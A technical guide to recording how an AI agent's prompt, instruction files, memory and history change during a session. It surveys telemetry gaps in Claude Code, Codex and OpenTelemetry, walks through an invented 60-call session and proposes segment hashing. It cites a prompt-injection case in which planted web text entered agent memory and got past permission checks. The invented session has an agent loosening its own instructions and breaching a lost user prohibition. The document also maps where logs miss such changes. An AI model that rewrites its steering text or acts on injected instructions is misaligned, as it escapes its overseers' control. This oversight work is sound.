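# Logging the changes an AI agent makes to its own prompt and reasoning during a session

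## How an agent can change its own instructions and history during a session

An AI agent consists of a language model that outputs commands and file edits and a program that carries them out. People now give agents tasks that take dozens or hundreds of steps, and when a task goes wrong, they read the logs to find out why. Those logs mostly record calls to the model and to tools. But an agent can also change the text that steers it while it works, and the log may have no separate entry for that change. For example, the agent may rewrite its file of standing instructions, or the program may shorten the conversation and drop a rule the user gave an hour earlier. The agent then works under different instructions, and someone reading the log later may be unable to tell when they changed or who or what changed them.

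Engineers call the program around the model the *harness*. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) uses the word for all the code that runs between model calls. This code assembles the prompt (the text sent to the model), runs tools, shortens the history, and reads and writes memory. A *session* is one continuous run of an agent on a task and includes many model calls. A *trace* is the log of one run, and a *span* is the part of the trace that records one operation, such as a model call or a tool call.

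### The agent loop

A language model retains nothing between calls, so for each call the harness rebuilds the text to include everything the model should take into account. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, does this.

The harness starts the prompt with base instructions for the model in use and a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the arguments it accepts. It then adds a message describing the sandbox, which limits the folders and networks the shell tool can reach. Next it adds the user's standing instructions, which Codex gathers from several places, and the current directory. The user's request comes last. The harness sends the prompt to the server, and the model returns either a message for the user or a tool call, such as a command that prints a file's contents. If the model returns a tool call, the harness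 runs it, adds the call and its output to the end of the prompt, and sends the whole prompt again. This loop stops when the model produces a message for the user and requests no more tools. A single request can take hundreds of tool calls.

OpenAI's server lets a client refer back to an earlier response instead of sending everything again. Codex does not use this feature, partly because some customers forbid OpenAI to retain their data. An auditor can therefore see everything the harness sent the model for a given call from a copy of that one request.

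The model receives more than the harness sends, because the provider's server supplies the system message, which has the highest priority, and decides the order of the opening parts. The *assembled prompt* is everything the harness sends to the model in one call: system prompt, instruction files, tool descriptions, memory and history. The *effective prompt* is what the model receives in that call, after any further edits by the server. A harness can log the assembled prompt in full but has only partial access to the effective prompt.

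While the loop runs normally, text is added only at the end of the prompt, so the old prompt is an exact prefix of the new one. OpenAI's engineers work to keep it that way because it saves money. The inference server stores its intermediate results for text the model has already processed (the *KV cache*), and it can reuse them only as far as the new prompt matches the old one exactly. So when the sandbox settings or the working directory change mid-conversation, Codex adds a new message where it can and leaves the old one alone. Anyone who reads the prompt afterwards can therefore see the old permissions, with the new ones further down. A harness that corrects earlier text in place removes the old wording from the next request.

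Every model has a context window, which limits the number of tokens (the fragments in which models process text) in one call, counting both input and output. When the history nears that limit, the harness replaces older history with a shorter summary or placeholder so that the prompt fits. This is called *compaction*. Codex does it automatically, and so does Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, according to Anthropic's guide to the context window. After a compaction, the prompt may consist largely of new text. The full transcript can survive outside the prompt, in what Shah and Kathrotia call the session history, but the model can access only the parts that the harness loads back.

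### What counts as self-modification during a session

If the model has only the prompt to go on, changing any part of the prompt changes the agent. *HarnessX* (Darwin Agent Team, 2026) treats the harness as separate from the model, and counts two agents with the same model but different harness configurations as behaviourally distinct. It also uses an automated process to revise the harness over several rounds of testing. Scores rose by an average of 14.5 percentage points across 15 pairings of model and benchmark, and by 44 points in the best case. Because these gains came from a deliberate search for improvements, they show how much a harness can change an agent's behaviour, but they can't be used to estimate the effect of a stray edit.

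*HarnessX* also shows that the text steering an agent can change in places people wouldn't think of as instructions. Its run loop lets extra code run at fixed points. This code can alter the system prompt at the start of a task and the history at the start of each step. It can alter the user's last message before a model call, and the response and its tool calls afterward. It can also change a tool's input or result. Only the events at the end of a step and the end of a task are read-only.

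*Self-modification during a session* is a change, caused by the agent or by its harness on its behalf, to text or settings that steer the agent's later calls in the same session. This definition excludes training, which changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to any text. Self-modification during a session leaves the weights unchanged. The definition also excludes changes that affect only later sessions. In *SelfSearch* (2026), for instance, an agent rewrites its own instructions, tools and task-level program between episodes, so each new episode starts with a different agent.

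Many changes affect both the current session and later ones. A note that an agent saves to memory at call 20 can steer call 21 and also a session next month. *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) builds this distinction into its design. A rule that the agent writes at one turn may provisionally affect the next turn, while a gate outside the agent decides whether the rule persists into later tasks. For the current session's log, the provisional effect is what matters, because a rule that the gate later rejects may already have steered thirty calls.

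### What can change, and when the change takes effect

A change to an agent's instructions can take effect long after it is written. In Claude Code, a project's `.claude` folder can hold an *instruction file*, which contains standing directions that the harness loads into the prompt. Claude Code's instruction file is CLAUDE.md, while other agents use AGENTS.md. According to Anthropic's help page *Give Claude context*, Claude Code reads CLAUDE.md at the start of a session, not on each turn. If someone edits the file during a session, the edit takes effect at the next compaction or when the user opens the file through the memory command. Otherwise, it takes effect in the next session.

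Skills, which are folders of written instructions that the agent loads for particular kinds of job, behave differently. Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills* explains that Claude Code watches the skill folders, so edits to a skill's text take effect during the running session. Claude Code also watches its settings files. According to Anthropic's guide to settings, it applies most edits immediately but reads some keys only at the start of a session. An agent with shell access could write to all three kinds of file with one command, and each change would take effect at a different time.

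For readers to understand a change to steering text, the log needs two entries: a *write record*, made when the text changes, and a *load record*, made when the changed text enters the prompt.

Changes to memory can be hard to track because the agent may save them in different places. Claude Code keeps auto memory, a folder of notes that the agent writes for itself, separate from the CLAUDE.md files that people write. When a user asks the agent to "remember" a rule, the agent saves it to auto memory according to Anthropic's memory guide, but appends it to a CLAUDE.md file according to the help page. The two locations load under different rules, and an auditor who watches only one can miss the change.

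The table lists the main things that can change. "Next call" means the change takes effect the next time the harness queries the model.

| What can change | Who writes it | When it takes effect | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction files | Users and their teams; the agent, on request or through any tool that can write files | Next reload. In Claude Code: compaction, the memory command, or the next session. Files in subfolders load when the agent works there | Anthropic |
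| Memory | The agent; users can edit it | The index loads at the start of the next session; a single note reaches the next call after the agent opens it | Anthropic |
| Tool and skill definitions | Developers, users, outside tool servers that revise their own lists; sometimes the agent | Tools: next call after the harness accepts the new list. Skills: within the session, once the agent loads them | Bolin; Anthropic |
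| Plans and to-do lists | The agent, through a planning tool | Next call, because the tool call joins the history | Bolin |
| Conversation history | The harness, which appends to it and compacts it; users who rewind it | Next call | Bolin; Anthropic |
| Sub-agent prompts | The main agent, which hands over a task and a slice of its own state | The sub-agent's first call; the main agent gets the result at its next call | Shah and Kathrotia |
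| Harness settings | Users, organisations, and the harness when it saves an approval | Most at once; some in the next session | Anthropic |
| Choice of model | The user; a skill while it is active; the harness, through a list of fallback models | Next call. A skill's choice lapses at the user's next message | Anthropic; Anthropic |
| KV cache | The inference server | Next call, if the server reuses the stored state | Shah and Kathrotia |

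Several rows overlap. A skill file in Claude Code can name the model to use, set how much effort the model spends, and list tools that the agent may use without asking permission, so editing the file can change permissions as well as instructions. The harness also writes some of its own settings. When a user answers a permission prompt with "Yes, and don't ask again", Claude Code saves a rule to a settings file and stops asking about that command. Agents also write skill files. According to Anthropic, the checking command in Claude Code can record a working recipe as a skill file for later runs.

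A main agent can delegate part of a task to a sub-agent with its own context window, and it writes the sub-agent's prompt. In Claude Code, the sub-agent returns only a summary and a little metadata, so this prompt steers calls that never appear in the main conversation.

The KV cache is an unusual entry because it is not text. Normally it affects only speed and cost. But a harness can also roll back, abandoning a line of work and removing those turns from the prompt, and a server that keeps the session open may still hold the cached results for them. Shah and Kathrotia report that these leftover results can change what the model does next, even though the removed text is absent from the request. They expect the problem mainly in such long-lived sessions, and less where the server matches cached results to the exact tokens of each new prompt. An exact copy of the prompt would not show this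 kind of change. It can also miss changes to harness settings. For example, Claude Code itself enforces the permission rules in its settings files, so a newly saved approval can alter what the agent may do without changing the prompt.

### Where a change begins

A change to an agent's steering text can begin with the agent, with the harness, or with something that the agent has read.

When the agent edits on purpose, the model makes a tool call to change steering text, such as saving a note, revising its plan or adding a line to an instruction file. Here, "on purpose" means that the edit is the evident purpose of the call and that no outside text prompted it; the term implies nothing about what goes on inside the model. Claude Code's auto memory depends on such edits, since the agent decides what would be useful in a later conversation.

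The harness can also rewrite the agent's context automatically, without a tool call, mainly through compaction but also by reloading a file. In an early version of Codex's compaction, the harness sent the conversation to the model with instructions to summarise it, then used the reply as the new history. The user triggered this by hand in that version, but the harness now triggers it automatically. Either way, the agent's own model may write the text that replaces its history, so a log that records only "compaction" shows what triggered the change but not who wrote the new text.

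The last source of changes is outside content. In a *prompt injection*, someone plants text in material that an agent will read, worded so that the model treats it as an instruction. Shah and Kathrotia cite an experiment in which a web agent read one manipulated product page, saved the planted instructions to its memory, and later recalled them on other websites, where they got past permission checks. The agent wrote this memory entry itself, as it would an ordinary note, but the text came from the product page, and a log of tool calls does not necessarily record that connection.

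*The Log is the Agent* (2026) argues that self-modification is dangerous in conventional designs because it is invisible and irreversible, so nobody has a faithful record of the change or a way to undo it. The paper uses this claim to argue for a particular architecture, which it does not test on a self-improving agent. The claim is weaker for edits that the agent makes through a file tool, because these usually leave at least the tool call behind and version control can often reverse them. It fits compaction much better, and it also fits a poisoned memory whose source is missing.

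An auditor needs to know where a change came from because each origin calls for a different response. Suppose an agent's instructions gain a line that relaxes a safety check. If the agent added it unprompted, the auditor needs to decide whether the agent should be able to write to that file. If the harness added it, for example by reloading an old note, the fault is in the code and will recur in every session that meets the same conditions, whatever the task. If the line came from a web page, it is a security incident, and investigators need to find out who planted it and which other sessions read the same page.

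A simpler explanation to rule out first is that a colleague changed the file in an editor. Anthropic's guide to hooks, which are commands that users attach to events in Claude Code, describes an event that fires when an editor or outside process modifies settings or skill files during a session. Claude Code also has events for loading instructions, compaction and switching models.

### An invented session of 60 calls

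The following example session is invented, including its events, numbers and harness. Unlike Claude Code, the harness rereads the instruction file before every call.

At call 1, a developer asks an agent to fix an online shop's checkout code and tells it not to change the billing table in the database. The developer types this rule into the conversation, and it isn't in any file.

By call 12, the agent has run the test suite several times, and some of the tests are slow. It uses a shell command to add the line "skip the slow tests" to its instruction file. The log shows this edit as a successful shell command.

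At call 13 the harness reloads the file and sends the new line to the model as one of its standing instructions. The model already had access to the line through the history, which includes the command that wrote it at call 12. But the line was only an argument in that command, and from call 13 the harness supplies it as an instruction at every call. If the agent had found the same advice in a README file at call 11 and copied it, the command at call 12 and its log entry could have been identical, even though the advice came from outside content.

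Suppose the harness divides each prompt into *segments*, separately identified pieces such as a file, a message or a tool description. The harness also computes a *content hash* for each segment, a short fingerprint that changes if the text changes. Between calls 12 and 13, the hash of the instruction file changes while those of the older messages stay the same. An analyst can match this change to the shell command, which names the file. If the agent had instead run a script that edited the file as one of many steps, the analyst might find no matching event in the log. A difference between two successive prompts that no logged event accounts for is an *unexplained change*.

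At call 31 the prompt has reached 150,000 tokens, and the harness compacts it to 20,000. The summary covers the files the agent has edited, the tests that still fail and the work that remains, but it leaves out the rule about the billing table. Every sentence in the summary may be true, and no tool call by the agent caused the omission. Such a loss is plausible, since Shah and Kathrotia cite measurements of similar losses in real compaction systems.

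The instruction file survives intact because the harness reloads it. After call 31, the prompt contains a line the agent wrote for its own convenience but no longer contains the user's prohibition. Claude Code could end up with the same prompt, though the agent's edit might take effect later. It rereads the project's main CLAUDE.md from disk after a compaction, but an instruction given only in conversation can be lost, so Anthropic advises users to move such instructions into the file. If nobody had used the memory command earlier, the agent's edit from call 12 would have taken effect only at call 31, in the same compaction that removed the user's rule.

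At call 44 the agent runs a command that changes the billing table. Someone reading the full transcript will find the prohibition at call 1 and the breach at call 44, and may well conclude that the agent ignored an instruction in its prompt. The assembled prompt for call 44 would show that this is wrong, because nothing in it forbids the change. The session ends at call 60 with a message that the checkout code works, and the model still has no access to the billing rule when it writes that message.

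## Find out what the existing logs leave out

A team that runs agents usually has several logs: telemetry from the harness, request logs at the model provider, and records from the operating system and the network. Each records some changes to steering text and misses others. An investigator who looks for the prompt used in a particular call will often find that nobody kept it. It makes sense to find out what the existing logs miss before building anything new.

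### Three kinds of gap

A log can fall short in three ways. It may contain nothing about the change (a *missing entry*). It may record that something happened but omit the text that changed (*missing content*). Or it may include the text but not connect it to the later prompts it altered (a *missing link*).

Entries are missing mostly because engineers put their logging code where the harness calls a model or runs a tool. Reloading an instruction file involves neither, so that code doesn't record it. During compaction, ordinary harness code replaces the old history with a summary, and this step is logged only if someone added code to log it.

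Sampling also removes entries. To save storage, a team may keep a random 10% of its traces. Whether a change and its effect are both kept then depends on where one trace ends and the next begins. Codex emits one trace per session, according to Daniel Vaughan's *Codex CLI Observability* (2026), a third-party guide, so sampling keeps or drops both together. In interactive use, Claude Code starts a new trace at every user prompt. If the agent saves a note while working on one prompt and reads it back while working on another, the two events are in different traces, and 10% sampling keeps both only 1% of the time.

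Prompts are long and often private, so most telemetry deliberately omits their text by default. Even when someone turns text logging on, length limits can remove the part that matters. Claude Code can log the arguments of tool calls, but it truncates each value at 512 characters, according to Anthropic's documentation. If the agent uses the file-writing tool to rewrite a 3,000-character instruction file and adds a rule at the bottom, the log will contain the unchanged top of the file but not the new rule.

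Even a log that records every command in full can leave out the link between an edit and the agent's instructions. In the 60-call session, such a log would contain the line that the agent added to its instruction file at call 12, but it would label the edit a shell command, the same as a command that runs the tests. To recognise the edit as a change of instructions, an analyst has to know that the harness loads that file and when it next did so.

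### OpenTelemetry's conventions

Much agent telemetry follows OpenTelemetry, an open standard for traces, metrics and logs. Its conventions fix the names of operations and fields so that different monitoring tools can read the same data. The April 2026 copy of OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* gives each field a requirement level. The operation name and provider are "Required", and token counts are "Recommended". System instructions, input messages, tool definitions, tool arguments and tool results are all "Opt-In", so an agent can fully comply with the standard while its traces contain none of the text that steers it.

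The document says that software should not capture instructions, inputs or outputs by default, but should let users opt in. An earlier version, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations*, allowed software to capture prompts as long as it offered a way to turn capture off. Traces from an older agent may therefore contain prompt text that traces from a newer one omit.

Changes made by the harness have a second problem, which is that the standard had no name for them. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, also in its April 2026 copy, lists eight operations:

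- chat, content generation and text completion
- embeddings and retrieval
- creating an agent and invoking one
- running a tool

None of the standard names for logged actions covers compaction, rewriting a prompt or writing to memory. A developer could invent names for these, but standard dashboards and queries wouldn't include them.

The conventions have since moved to a separate repository for generative AI, and OpenTelemetry's *Moved* warns that nobody maintains the old page. TrueFoundry, a company that sells AI infrastructure, reports that the new repository still has "Development" status and now defines memory operations alongside inference, retrieval and tool calls. TrueFoundry's list doesn't mention compaction, but it may be incomplete.

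nagkumar91 (2026), a contributor on GitHub, proposed draft code in February to instrument the memory library Mem0. Each memory span can carry the memory's identifier, its scope (user, agent or session) and an update strategy, which is "merge" when the agent adds a memory and "overwrite" when it updates one. Recording the memory's content is again opt-in. Without the content, an auditor could learn that the agent overwrote a memory at call 20, but not the old or new wording. This is better than having no entry, but it only covers memory that passes through an instrumented library. An agent can change Claude Code's auto memory, for example, with any command that writes files.

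### Claude Code's telemetry

Claude Code can export counters, event records and traces, and Anthropic documents a separate switch for each. Export is off until someone configures it. The events then record a lot about timing, cost and permissions, but by default they include almost none of the session's text.

The existing logs record some changes to the agent well. Every request event includes the model's name, so a model switch appears at the next call. When the permission mode changes, an event records the old mode, the new mode and usually the trigger. If an organisation manages Claude Code's settings centrally, an event also fires when those settings change during a session, and the organisation can choose to include a content hash of the settings.

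Anthropic describes no comparable event for instruction files or auto memory. When an agent edits CLAUDE.md, the default telemetry records an ordinary tool result, with the tool's name, whether it succeeded, how long it took, and the size of its input and output in bytes. Claude Code also counts accepted and rejected uses of its editing tools by file language, so an edit to CLAUDE.md leaves a small clue by adding one to the Markdown count. A shell command that makes the same edit doesn't change that count.

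Other changes produce an entry without its content:

- The compaction event contains the trigger, the duration and approximate token counts before and after, but no summary.
- When a hook adds text to the prompt, the log gives the number of characters.
- When the agent activates a skill, the log gives the skill's name, or a placeholder if the user wrote the skill. It contains no hash of the skill's text, so the entry looks the same before and after an edit.

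Claude Code's permission events don't always link an allowed command to the user's earlier answer that allowed it. When a user answers "Yes, and don't ask again", the event records that choice as the source of the decision. In the interactive program, later calls that match the saved rule have the source "config", which also covers project settings, company policy and several other things. The event for a later call therefore shows that Claude Code allowed the command without asking, but not which of these was the reason.

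Administrators can log more content by turning on tool details. The log then includes shell commands in full, but other tool arguments keep the 512-character limit and a limit of about 4,000 characters for the whole call. As a result, the log contains all of a rule that the agent appends with a long shell command, but may contain only half of the same rule if the agent uses the file-writing tool.

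Claude Code can also log the body of each request. The logged body is the assembled prompt as the harness sends it, minus the model's earlier extended thinking, which Claude Code always removes. By default, Claude Code cuts off a body inside a log event at 60 KB, which is about 15,000 tokens at roughly four characters per token. Even the shortened 20,000-token prompt after call 31 of the 60-call session wouldn't fit. Reconstructing prompts therefore requires a different value of the same setting, which makes Claude Code write each complete body to a file and put only the file's location in the event.

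Claude Code has a debugging mode that comes close to a load record for the system prompt. When user-prompt logging is also on, Claude Code emits the system prompt the first time a session sends each distinct version, and again after compaction. Anthropic advises against using this mode in production, and interactive sessions need Anthropic's permission to use it.

Claude Code saves a transcript of each session on the user's machine, and the telemetry contains identifiers that match entries in the transcript. The transcript can supply text that the exported events omit. But Anthropic treats the file's format as internal and changes it between versions. Claude Code also deletes transcripts after 30 days unless someone sets another period.

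### Codex's telemetry

OpenAI's Codex has similar defaults. vishnu-oai's *OpenTelemetry events*, a September 2025 change to the Codex documentation, describes export as disabled and prompt text as redacted by default. Daniel Vaughan (2026) lists seven kinds of event in a later version: the start of a conversation, API requests over two kinds of connection, streamed responses, user prompts, tool decisions and tool results. None of them records a compaction or the loading of an instruction file.

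The event logged at the start of a conversation includes the sandbox and approval settings. If the sandbox settings change partway through, Codex adds a message to the prompt, but none of the listed events corresponds to that message. An auditor who relies on those events would see only the starting settings and might assume they still applied at the end of the session.

Tool results in Codex include an excerpt of the output, but a command that appends a line to a file normally prints nothing. What gets logged also depends on how an organisation runs Codex. In April 2026, Daniel Vaughan found that Codex emitted no telemetry when another program used it as a tool server.

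### Logs outside the harness

The model provider's servers receive every assembled prompt and apply any edits of their own. Whether a customer can read those requests afterwards depends on the contract and the product. OpenAI offers logs of Codex activity to Enterprise and Edu customers through its Compliance Platform, but customers who forbid OpenAI to retain their data can't expect it to produce old prompts. Claude Code records Anthropic's identifier for each request, and when it connects directly to Anthropic with tracing on, it also records a link to the server's trace. An investigator can use either to ask the provider about a specific request, but the link doesn't give access to the trace itself.

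Even a complete provider log may also leave out the cause of a change. The provider receives the new line in the instruction file at call 13, but the file and the process that edited it are on the customer's machine. The log would contain the line's wording and the time, but no information about the cause except what happens to be in the conversation.

Operating-system logs, by contrast, can record which process wrote to which file, whatever the harness reports, so they can catch a script that edits an instruction file as one of many steps. Holmwood found in *Mind the Gap* (2026) that Claude Code's harness started processes that its tool telemetry did not report. However, a file log normally gives the path and time of a change but not the text, and it covers every program on the machine. OpenAI similarly complains that traditional security logs show that a file changed or a process started,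 but not why.

Network logs record even less about changes to the prompt. OpenShell, NVIDIA's sandbox for agents, logs every outbound connection attempt with its host, port, calling program and whether the sandbox allowed it, according to NVIDIA's *What is the best way to audit what an AI coding agent* (2026). If an agent copied an instruction from a web page, this log could show that it contacted the site a minute earlier, but it wouldn't contain the page or the edit. According to the same page, OpenShell also keeps a history of its own security policy, with each revision, the time it loaded and a hash that users can check against their own copy. That history is a more useful model for what an auditor would want for an instruction file.

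### What token counts reveal

Even with all content logging switched off, harness telemetry usually includes token counts, and some changes show up in them. At call 31 of the 60-call session, the prompt falls from 150,000 tokens to 20,000, and an analyst could infer compaction from that fall alone.

There are other explanations to rule out. The user may have cleared or rewound the conversation, or the two calls may belong to different conversations, since a sub-agent starts with its own short prompt. Claude Code labels each request with the part of the program that sent it, so an analyst can limit the comparison to calls from the main conversation.

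The arithmetic has a trap in it. Claude Code's `input_tokens` field excludes anything the server read from its cache or wrote to it, and in a long session that is most of the prompt. The full length is:

total input = `input_tokens` + `cache_read_tokens` + `cache_creation_tokens`

OpenTelemetry's field for input tokens should already include cached tokens. Adding the cache fields to it would count them twice.

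Small edits are hard to see in these totals. If an instruction changes from "run the slow tests" to "skip the slow tests", the prompt stays the same length even though the instruction is now the opposite. An edit that adds five tokens is hardly easier to find, because each call also appends a tool call and its output, which may be hundreds of tokens long.

The separate cache counts can still reveal such an edit, because a change near the start of the prompt leaves the server little to reuse. Suppose a prompt has 60,000 tokens and the next call adds 1,000. If nothing else changed, the server reads about 60,000 tokens from its cache and processes 1,000. If one word changed in an instruction file 4,000 tokens from the start, the server can reuse only about the first 4,000 and must process the remaining 57,000. The total is 61,000 in both cases, so it doesn't show the edit.

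A drop in the cached-token count only hints at an edit. Cached text also expires, and the shorter of the two lifetimes in Anthropic's documentation is five minutes, which a slow test run could exceed. Expiry usually loses the whole stored prompt, whereas an edit leaves the text before it reusable, so the size of the drop helps to tell them apart. A harness that changes its list of tools can cause a similar drop. An edit in the newest part of the prompt doesn't change the count, because the server has to process that part anyway.

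### Test the logs one change at a time

Documentation describes what a log should contain under a particular configuration and version. Teams change both, so it is safer to make test changes to the agent's prompt and reasoning and check which logs record them. A grid can organize the test, with possible changes as rows and log sources as columns.

1. Configure the logs as they will run in production, including any sampling, and confirm that events arrive. For Claude Code, Anthropic suggests submitting a prompt and looking for the matching event. This check matters because a settings file in a project can switch off one of the signals unless the organisation's settings prevent it.
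2. List the changes that the harness permits: edits to instruction files, memory, skills, tools, plans and settings, compaction, sub-agent prompts and switches of model. Give each route its own row. An edit through the file tool, a shell command, a script and a person's text editor can leave four different sets of entries.
3. Run one session without any change, to see what normal variation looks like, especially in the cache counts.
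4. Make each change once, in its own session, using a phrase that appears nowhere else. Then let the agent run until the change takes effect. For CLAUDE.md that may mean forcing a compaction.
5. Search each log for the change and mark the cell: no entry, an entry without the text, the text without a link to later prompts, or all of it.

One trial per cell shows what a log can contain, but measuring how often an investigator would notice the change requires repeated trials.

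The table applies this to the 60-call session, on the assumption that the invented harness emits the same telemetry as Claude Code. It also adds a row for an edit made by a script. Network I/O has no column because a log like OpenShell's would show only a connection to the model provider at each call.

| Change | Telemetry, default settings | Telemetry with tool details | Complete request bodies | Operating-system file log |
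|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call 12: a shell command adds "skip the slow tests" to the instruction file | A successful shell command and its size | The full command | The command, in the history sent at call 13 | A write to the file, without the text |
| The same edit, made inside a script | A successful shell command and its size | The command that started the script | The command that started the script | A write by the script's process, without the text |
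| Call 13: the edited file enters the prompt | No entry; cache reads fall | No entry; cache reads fall | The new line, among the standing instructions | A read of the file, if the log covers reads |
| Call 31: a summary replaces the history | Trigger; about 150,000 tokens before and 20,000 after | The same | The old history in one request, the summary in the next | No entry |
| Call 31: the billing rule drops out | No entry | No entry | The rule in one request and not in the next | No entry |

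The last row explains call 44, but no source has an entry for it. The complete request bodies contain the evidence, but to find it, someone would have to compare a 150,000-token prompt with its replacement and notice that one sentence was missing. With default telemetry, the investigator would see a compaction at call 31 and a successful shell command at call 44, but couldn't establish that the two were connected.

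Turning on tool details improves the row for call 12 but nothing below the script. Most of the benefit comes from keeping the requests, but the row for the script still has no cause unless the analyst also has the file log. Together, the requests and the file log show the changed line, the time of the write and the process responsible.

### Whether to keep the content

OpenTelemetry cites good reasons for leaving text out, including the cost of storage, regulation, and the need to give different people access to operational data and to user data. Separate access matters because a company's monitoring system may be open to many engineers who should not read a colleague's conversations or a customer's records. In Claude Code, events can carry the developer's email address, and a request body contains the whole conversation, including every file and command output that the agent has read. Together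 they form a detailed record of one employee's work, which may include passwords.

Logging every prompt in full can take less storage than one might expect, because a system can store each repeated segment only once. If the prompt grows steadily from 10,000 tokens to 150,000 over the first 30 calls, the requests add up to about 2.4 million tokens, or nearly 10 MB of text. Each prompt contains the previous one, so only around 0.6 MB of that text is distinct.

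The auditor wants content logging turned on before an incident, because turning it on afterward can't recover what the model received during the incident. Without the text, the log entry is the same whether a line speeds up the tests or disables a safety check. OpenAI's guidance for security teams includes a sample Codex configuration that turns on prompt logging, which is off by default. For an agent that can change production data, the auditor's argument seems stronger, provided that the text is stored outside the general monitoring system.

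When telemetry is large or sensitive, OpenTelemetry recommends that production systems store the content separately, under its own access rules, and keep a reference to it in the trace. The harness should upload the content whether or not sampling keeps the trace, which also removes one cause of missing entries.

A team that can't keep everything might store instruction files, memory and tool descriptions in full, but only content hashes for the conversation. In the 60-call session, this would preserve the exact wording of the edit at call 12. The billing rule was in the developer's first message, so an auditor would see only that this message's hash was present at call 30 and absent after the compaction. The auditor would then know to ask the developer what the message said.

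However, someone could recover a short policy from its hash by guessing the wording and hashing each guess, so Anthropic exports the hash of an organisation's managed settings only on request. They could recover a user's one-line instruction the same way. Computing the hash with a secret key prevents this, as long as the people who read the logs don't hold the key.

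## Record the prompt that the model receives at every call

To find the lost billing rule in the 60-call session by hand, someone would have to compare two long prompts. A program can make that comparison at every call and report any differences that can't be traced to a logged event.

### Split, hash and compare

The method has six steps.

1. Split the assembled prompt into segments, with one segment for each thing that can change separately: a tool description, an instruction file, a memory note, a block of the system prompt, a message. Label each with its place, such as `file:AGENTS.md`. The harness should do this before it joins the pieces, because afterwards several files may form one string with no marked boundaries.
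2. Compute a content hash for each segment. SHA-256, a standard hash function, turns text of any length into 32 bytes.
3. Store the text under its hash, unless the store already has it.
4. Log the ordered list of labels and hashes for the call, along with the model's name and the request settings.
5. Compare the list with the one for the previous call in the same conversation. A sub-agent has its own prompt, so its calls need a separate sequence of lists.
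6. Match every difference to a logged event. Whatever is left is an unexplained change.

In pseudocode:

```
previous = []
for each call in one conversation:
    current = []
    for (label, text) in split(prompt):
        h = sha256(text)
        if h not in store:
            store[h] = text
        current.append((label, h))
    log(call_id, current, sha256(request_body), settings)

    for change in diff(previous, current):
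        event = find_event(change, since=previous_call)
        if event:
            link(change, event)
        else:
            report_unexplained(change)
    previous = current
```

On an ordinary call, the old list is an exact prefix of the new one, so only the appended segments need to be traced to a source. Appended segments can't be trusted by default, because code that adds text to the prompt can also put it at the end. A new message from the model should have the same hash as the response to the previous call. A tool result should match the output that the harness recorded, and a user message should match something the user sent.

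An event matches a change exactly only if it contains the hash of the new text, which is one reason to put that hash in the write record. Happening at about the right time isn't enough. Often the log has only a plausible match, such as a shell command that names the changed file. It makes sense to report plausible matches separately, because a second edit to the same file could go unnoticed.

The harness can use the hash of the whole request body to check the splitting code. If it puts the stored segments back together and gets a different hash, some text reached the request without passing through that code.

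At call 13 of the 60-call session, the harness's records account exactly for the new shell command and its output, but they contain only a plausible match for the instruction file's new hash. Even if a script had edited the file and left no match in the records, the analyst could open both versions from the store and see the added line.

The compaction event at call 31 accounts for the removal of every old message, including the one with the billing rule, so a change can be explained and still do harm. But the log now lists the removed messages, and the store has the full text of each.

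### What it costs to store

Take a session of 200 calls whose prompts average 100,000 tokens. At 4 bytes a token, saving every prompt whole takes:

200 × 100,000 × 4 bytes = 80 MB

Suppose the prompt grows steadily from 20,000 tokens to 180,000, and the harness discards little on the way. Then nearly all the text that ever appeared is still in the final prompt, and storing each distinct text once takes:

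180,000 × 4 bytes = 0.72 MB

The lists of hashes, at an average of 200 segments per call, add:

200 × 200 × 32 bytes = 1.28 MB

The total is 2 MB, one-fortieth of the original figure, and most of it is hashes. A team that wants to save more space can log only the changes to the list. With steady growth, the final prompt has at most about 400 segments, so the additions come to under 13 KB. With only changes logged, one lost entry would make every later list unreliable, so the harness should still log a full list now and then. Doing so every 20 calls adds about 64 KB.

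These savings depend on where the harness divides the prompt. If a 15,000-token system prompt is a single segment and includes the current time, the store saves a new copy at every call, for a total of 12 MB. Putting the time in its own segment reduces that to one copy of the rest of the prompt plus a few kilobytes for the times. Screenshots are a bigger problem because they rarely repeat exactly. Shah and Kathrotia estimate that an archive of full screenshots takes hundreds of megabytes to gigabytes per thousand state transfers, compared with about half a megabyte for text records that only point to their content.

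Recording the prompt adds little time to a model call, which takes seconds. When Shah and Kathrotia ran their own logging code 2,500 times at the point where the harness assembles the prompt, it took a median of 12.5 microseconds and wrote 499 bytes, enough for about fifteen full hashes. Their record covers rule files, tool descriptions and recalled memories rather than every message, so the method here would take longer. Hashing a 400 KB prompt from scratch takes roughly a millisecond on an ordinary processor, and the harness can skip segments it has already hashed.

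### Tilth, a harness that logs its prompts

*Hyper-observability* describes Tilth, a small agent harness that already does part of this. Tilth runs unattended, so its developers treat the log as a run's only supervision. Before sending each user message, Tilth logs an event with the text, the iteration number and the role of the model that will receive it (worker, evaluator or self-improvement). It also logs which memory channels supplied the message, with each channel's length, a short hash and whether the harness truncated it. When the model replies, Tilth logs the token counts and the reason the response ended.

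The channel hashes serve as segment hashes. If one changes between two iterations, the auditor knows which part of memory to check. But Tilth caps the length of the text it logs, so when a long channel changes, the log may not include the part that changed. The standing prompts are plain files that Tilth sends verbatim every turn. Users can edit these files between runs, so an auditor should keep the versions used in each run.

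The field's name suggests that the short hash keeps eight characters. If they are hexadecimal, there are about 4.3 billion possible values, which is enough to detect a change in one channel. The keys of a shared store need full hashes, because among 77,000 distinct texts there is an even chance that two have the same short hash.

Tilth doesn't automatically compare each prompt with the previous one. After a run, its developers give the log to a second agent and ask it to flag anything anomalous. They say this has exposed several bugs in the harness and weaknesses in the prompts. The second agent might notice that an evaluator's verdict doesn't fit its stated concern, which comparing hashes can't reveal, but it might also miss a changed line in a long log that a hash comparison would catch. The developers also warn that a worker with shell access can reach the log file, so the log needs to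 be protected from the agent being logged.

### Where to capture the prompt

A team can capture prompts inside the harness, at a gateway (a server that passes requests from the harness to the provider), or at the provider.

| Capture point | What the record contains | What it lacks | Calls it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the harness | The assembled prompt, divided by source, next to the harness's own events and settings | Later edits by a gateway or the provider's server | Calls from code that skips the logging function |
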